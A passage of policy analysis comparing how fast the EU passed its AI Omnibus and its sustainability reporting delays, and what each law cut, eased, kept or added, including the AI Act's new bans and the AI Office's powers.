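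The critics included a public body and a think tank as well as campaigners. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, Ireland's human rights body, IHREC, objected to the lack of assessment and consultation. While the final negotiations were under way, the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin concluded in *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* that it was too late for a proper assessment of the AI bill.

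The Commission had presented the AI Omnibus as a limited, technical exercise. That description was reasonable for the new dates, although an impact assessment could have estimated the harm from leaving high-risk systems under lighter rules for another 16 months. The description was less accurate for the other changes, because they altered who supervises AI systems and what companies must do.

Some outside bodies examined the bill before its adoption. The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, and the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, issued its own on 18 March. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, adopted its opinion on 7 May, the day the negotiators reached their deal.

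DIGITALEUROPE and the civil society groups both thought the procedure was too rushed for substantive changes, although they wanted opposite results. Splitting the bill would have addressed only part of their criticism. The sustainability cuts had their own bill, but the Ombudsman still found that the Commission had prepared it badly.

### Six days before the old deadline

The Danish presidency scheduled the first discussion of the AI Omnibus for 15 December, less than four weeks after the proposal. It acknowledged that governments and national parliaments were probably still studying the text, but wanted to move quickly because of the August deadline.

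Additions to the bill soon threatened the timetable. Spain wanted a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to hold up the bill. Finland warned in February that new bans and other complications would push adoption closer to August. Companies and public bodies needed to know well before then which rules would apply. Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of the deadlines should remain the bill's main objective.

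The Council and Parliament each adopted a negotiating mandate in March 2026. Unlike in 2025, their positions differed, so they went into trilogue. They failed to reach a deal in April and agreed on 7 May, with less than three months left.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, 78 days after the deal. EU laws usually enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, 11 days after the old deadline of 2 August. Lawmakers therefore chose the third day, 27 July, so that the delay would take effect before the old duties applied.

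From May, companies could reasonably expect the delay, but until 27 July the law still required them to be ready on 2 August. A small firm could either rely on the political agreement and wait to build its testing and record-keeping systems, or prepare on time and risk spending money earlier than it needed to. Second-wave companies under the CSRD faced a similar choice in early 2025, but for weeks instead of months, and their first reports were not due until the following year.

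### Comparing the three timetables

| Law | What it changed | Proposed | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-the-clock directive | Dates | 26 February 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 49 |
| Omnibus I Directive | Content | 26 February 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 365 |
| AI Omnibus | Dates and content | 19 November 2025 | 24 July 2026 | 247 |

The AI delay took about five times as long as the sustainability delay, which took 49 days. A separate AI bill that moved as quickly would have been published on 7 January 2026, almost seven months before the old deadline. However, the AI Omnibus made its substantive changes 118 days faster than the sustainability package did. Companies covered by the sustainability laws learned early that they had more time, but waited a full year to find out which of them would still have to comply.

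These figures suggest that a bill which only changes dates can pass very quickly when Parliament and the Council accept it without amendment. Splitting the AI Omnibus might still not have saved 198 days, because members of Parliament could have tried to add other changes to a separate delay, or refused to vote on it until they knew what would happen to the substantive changes. The EU's heads of state and government had also backed the sustainability delay.

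The three laws are also not independent tests, because two of them came from the same package and the delay in one affected the pace of the other. Once the stop-the-clock directive had moved the dates, lawmakers could spend the rest of 2025 arguing over the cuts without an imminent deadline. The AI Omnibus negotiators had to finish before 2 August 2026, which probably explains much of the difference between 247 days and 365.

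## Whether delay led to weaker rules

In July 2025, civil society groups cited the sustainability laws as a warning that changes to the AI Act could go too far. Negotiators agreed on the sustainability cuts on 8 December 2025, less than eight months after the stop-the-clock directive entered into force. The Omnibus I Directive followed in February 2026 and went further than the Commission had proposed. The AI Omnibus changed less. It eased some duties, added others and left most of the requirements for high-risk systems as they were.

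### What the Omnibus I Directive cut

| Rule | Original law | Commission's bills, February 2025 | Final law, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRD: EU companies covered | Listed companies, and any company exceeding two of three limits: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million assets | More than 1,000 employees | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover |
| CSDDD: EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | No change | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
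| CSDDD: start for the largest companies | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |

The final CSRD rules cover about 6,500 companies and exempt about 85% of those previously covered, according to XBRL International's *CSRD Revisions and Digital Reporting* (2026), an account of a talk by the Commission official Ines Rohmer. That implies roughly 37,000 companies dropped out. The Commission's proposal would have exempted about 80%. For example, it would have still covered a company with 1,200 employees and €300 million in turnover, which the final rules exempt because they add a turnover limit.

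Non-EU companies must now have more than €450 million in EU turnover to be covered, up from €150 million. EFRAG, which advises the Commission on reporting standards, estimated that this would cut the number covered from about 10,000 to about 1,200, according to ESG Today's *Omnibus Cuts Non-EU Companies in the Scope of CSRD*.

The new CSDDD thresholds match those for the first group of companies in the original timetable. The second and third groups, which were due to start in 2028 and 2029, are now exempt. The directive also postponed the CSDDD a second time, as the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* records. Member states now have until July 2028 to transpose it, and companies must comply by July 2029.

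The largest companies also have less to do once the rules apply to them. The directive deleted the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, which sets out how a company will bring its business into line with climate targets. Companies can first look for likely harm using information they can reasonably obtain, and then examine only the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. The directive caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and leaves civil liability to national law, so a victim's chance of compensation may depend on the country.

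Companies that remain under the CSRD have less to report. The European Commission adopted shorter reporting standards on 3 July 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). EFRAG's draft had cut the mandatory items of information by 61%, which EFRAG expected to reduce companies' reporting costs by an average of 34%. EFRAG assessed the benefits of the reports to investors and the public mainly in words because they were hard to quantify. One of the Commission's own changes to the draft lets financial firms leave out investments that they manage for clients.

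The EU also dropped the option of stricter checks on the reports. Auditors will only ever have to give "limited assurance", which involves less checking than a full audit, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). In November 2026 the Commission was consulting on standards for these limited checks.

Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* summed up the trend as "fewer companies in scope, later and lighter obligations". However, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Omnibus I simplification package* (2025) said the changes would help businesses "without compromising the integrity and objectives of the existing directives". The Commission argued that the largest companies probably have the biggest impact on the climate and the environment. Size is a reasonable basis for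 setting priorities, but a company's risk of causing harm also depends on what it makes and where it buys its materials.

### A company with 800 employees

An unlisted packaging company with 800 employees and €200 million in turnover, for example, would have been in the CSRD's second wave. The stop-the-clock directive moved the second wave's first reports from 2026 to 2028. The Omnibus I Directive then exempted the company before it had published a report. According to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026), only companies above the new limits have to report from 2027.

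A listed competitor of the same size would have been in the first wave, which the EU did not delay, so it would have had to report on 2024. The Omnibus I Directive then offered such companies an exemption for 2025 and 2026, after which the new limits exempted them permanently. But member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the CSRD changes into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). If a country used all of that time, the competitor would have had to publish its report on 2025 before the exemption became law there.

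The packaging company may still get questions from customers that have to report. Under the new rules, companies with up to 1,000 employees can refuse to provide information that a voluntary reporting standard doesn't cover.

### Whether the delay caused the cuts

The order of events fits the critics' prediction, but the Commission had planned the cuts before it proposed the delay. Commission President von der Leyen first mentioned the omnibus in November 2024, three months before either bill appeared.

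The delay also does not explain which companies the EU exempted, since it chose them by size. The EU never postponed the CSRD for the first wave, yet it exempted the smaller companies in that wave too. It left the CSDDD's main start dates for the second and third groups unchanged in 2025 and then exempted both groups. It delayed the start date for the largest companies twice, and they still have to comply.

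The delay made the cuts easier to pass. Without it, second-wave companies would have been preparing or publishing reports for the 2025 financial year when the Omnibus I Directive appeared. Most would already have paid for data systems and auditors, so exempting these companies would have saved less money. Investors would also have had thousands more reports to use, and might have objected to losing them. The second-wave companies that remain covered will use the shorter standards from the start.

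Lobbying is another explanation for the depth of the cuts. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, examines lobby meetings. It finds that of the 110 organisations listed for a closed Commission roundtable on 6 February 2025, at least two thirds were businesses and only 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. ExxonMobil met the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, the day before the roundtable, and later said the CSDDD had been "modified because of our advocacy".

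These records show that business had much better access than its critics, but not how much each meeting changed the law. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their influence. But the roundtable took place 20 days before the Commission proposed the delay, so business was already shaping the package by then.

### What the AI Omnibus eased

The AI Omnibus weakened a duty that already applied. From February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission had wanted to go further by removing the companies' duty and instead requiring governments and itself to encourage training.

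The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component". Meeting that definition is one of the main ways AI in a product becomes high-risk. Systems used only for convenience, performance or similar purposes no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. An AI system that only shortens waiting times for a lift would probably not count, but one that detects a failing brake still would.

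Small and medium-sized firms, and firms that have just outgrown that category ("small mid-caps"), can use a shorter, simpler form for their technical records. Fines for small mid-caps are now capped at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower.

Providers can still decide that a system used in an Annex III area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. They must record their reasons and register the system in an EU database, though registration now requires less information. The Commission had proposed to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it, so journalists and campaigners can still see which systems providers have exempted.

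The AI Omnibus also loosens a restriction on companies' use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. They may use the data only where strictly necessary, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The change could help companies find discrimination they would otherwise miss, but it also lets more companies handle sensitive data.

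### Machinery

The largest change to the Act's coverage of products was to machinery. Under the original Act, machines with high-risk AI had to comply with both the AI Act and EU machinery law. The AI Omnibus moves machinery to a second list in Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products on that list. The EU has to write similar requirements into the products' own safety laws instead.

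An industrial robot might use AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. If that system counts as high-risk, its maker will have to follow AI requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery law. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's rules for other products start to apply. The recitals of the European Union's regulation call for protection consistent with the AI Act's.

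Whether workers lose protection therefore depends on rules that the Commission has yet to write. If it copies the AI Act's requirements closely, manufacturers will mainly save on duplicate procedures. If it writes weaker rules or misses the date, the robot's AI could face less scrutiny than AI in a lift. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the same treatment for radio equipment but got a smaller concession. Under that concession, a product no longer meets one of the conditions for high-risk status if it needs an outside assessment only because of matters such as radio interference.

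### What stayed the same

The AI Omnibus did not shorten the high-risk list in Annex III, which still covers software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness. Providers of this software will still have to meet the Act's main high-risk requirements once the new dates arrive.

The rules for general-purpose AI models also kept their timetable and began to apply in August 2025, although the business leaders' letter that July had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission could fine providers of these models from 2 August 2026. It can no longer give codes of practice for these models general legal force, but it must publish its assessment of whether the codes are adequate.

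Most of the Act's transparency duties also began on 2 August 2026. For example, a company must usually tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Companies got extra time only for the duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market.

### What the AI Omnibus added

Two new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

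The bans can also affect general image generators. A provider breaks the law if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can predictably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes. A provider with effective safeguards does not break the law just because someone gets around them once. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

The AI Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It has the same role for AI in the very large online platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act. It can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of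 the company's average daily turnover. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected breach, it must say within four months whether it will act.

Some companies that supply AI to others also face a stronger duty. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give the customer documentation, technical access and details of known weaknesses. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out such a change in advance. Providers that break the duty can now be fined.

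Parliament and the Council made the Commission's sustainability bill harsher, but they changed the AI bill in both directions.

### Whether the AI delay only bought time

The law firm White & Case argues in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay gives companies more time but "does not materially reduce the work required". This is largely true for a company whose system remains high-risk. A bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

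But White & Case also advises clients to check whether the new definition of a safety component lets them stop treating some systems as high-risk. The AI Omnibus removes the high-risk compliance work for those systems altogether.

Even if the EU never changes the duties again, the delay also reduces protection for people affected by high-risk systems until those duties apply. Someone whom a recruitment program wrongly rejects in 2027 can still rely on data protection and equality law. But until December of that year, the program's provider does not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality, testing and human oversight, which might have prevented the mistake.

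For some products, the effect could last for years because systems already on the market are exempt. The AI Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one lift with a particular AI safety system in July 2028, it can keep selling identical ones after 2 August without meeting the new duties.

Parliament and the Council wrote that the AI Omnibus would help companies comply "without reducing the level of protection". That claim is more accurate about what the high-risk duties require than about when they apply. The delay could still improve protection later if it leads to better standards and better-prepared authorities, because companies and inspectors would then apply the rules more consistently. The first real evidence will come after December 2027.

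### Why the GDPR is different

The sustainability precedent only partly fits the second bill in the Digital Omnibus, which would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so lawmakers have no future application date to postpone. They could suspend duties that companies already follow, but people would then lose existing rights. The EU can still cut back the law, as it did with the CSRD.

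In this respect the GDPR resembles the CSRD's first wave, whose companies got lighter duties instead of a later start. The AI literacy duty was also already in force when lawmakers eased it. Once a law applies, it may be too late to postpone it, but lawmakers can still weaken it.

The Commission's bill of November 2025 proposed several changes to the GDPR:

- **Personal data:** information would not count as personal data for a company that has no realistic way of identifying the person, even if another company could.
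- **AI development:** companies could rely on their "legitimate interests" to use personal data for building and running AI, which would not require consent. They would have to apply safeguards and let people object.
- **Data breaches:** companies would report a breach to the authorities only if it posed a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.
- **Access requests:** companies could more easily refuse requests for a copy of someone's data if they considered them abusive.

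The first change could have the widest effect, because the GDPR protects only personal data. A company that receives records without names might not have to follow the GDPR for those records, even though the sender could still identify everyone in them.

Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR bill when the AI Omnibus entered into force, according to White & Case. Unlike the AI Omnibus, the GDPR bill had no approaching deadline, so its opponents had more time to challenge it.

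### Openings for further delays and cuts

The CSDDD shows that one postponement can lead to another. The EU has also delayed its deforestation law twice. The AI Omnibus could create similar pressure to postpone again because it requires the Commission to request additional standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. These additional standards will build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, so further delays to the harmonised standards would delay them too.

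The "digital fitness check", a review of the EU's digital laws that the Commission opened in November 2025, could lead to further cuts. Kergueno and colleagues warn that the Commission's planned new rules on preparing laws would let a single commissioner approve exemptions from public consultation, and would not require closed "reality checks" with selected groups to be balanced or transparent. If they are right, the Commission could prepare another omnibus in much the same way as the first.

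The Commission can also ease some AI Act duties without a new law. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where product safety laws already provide equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not also apply. It cannot lower the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block its decisions within three months.
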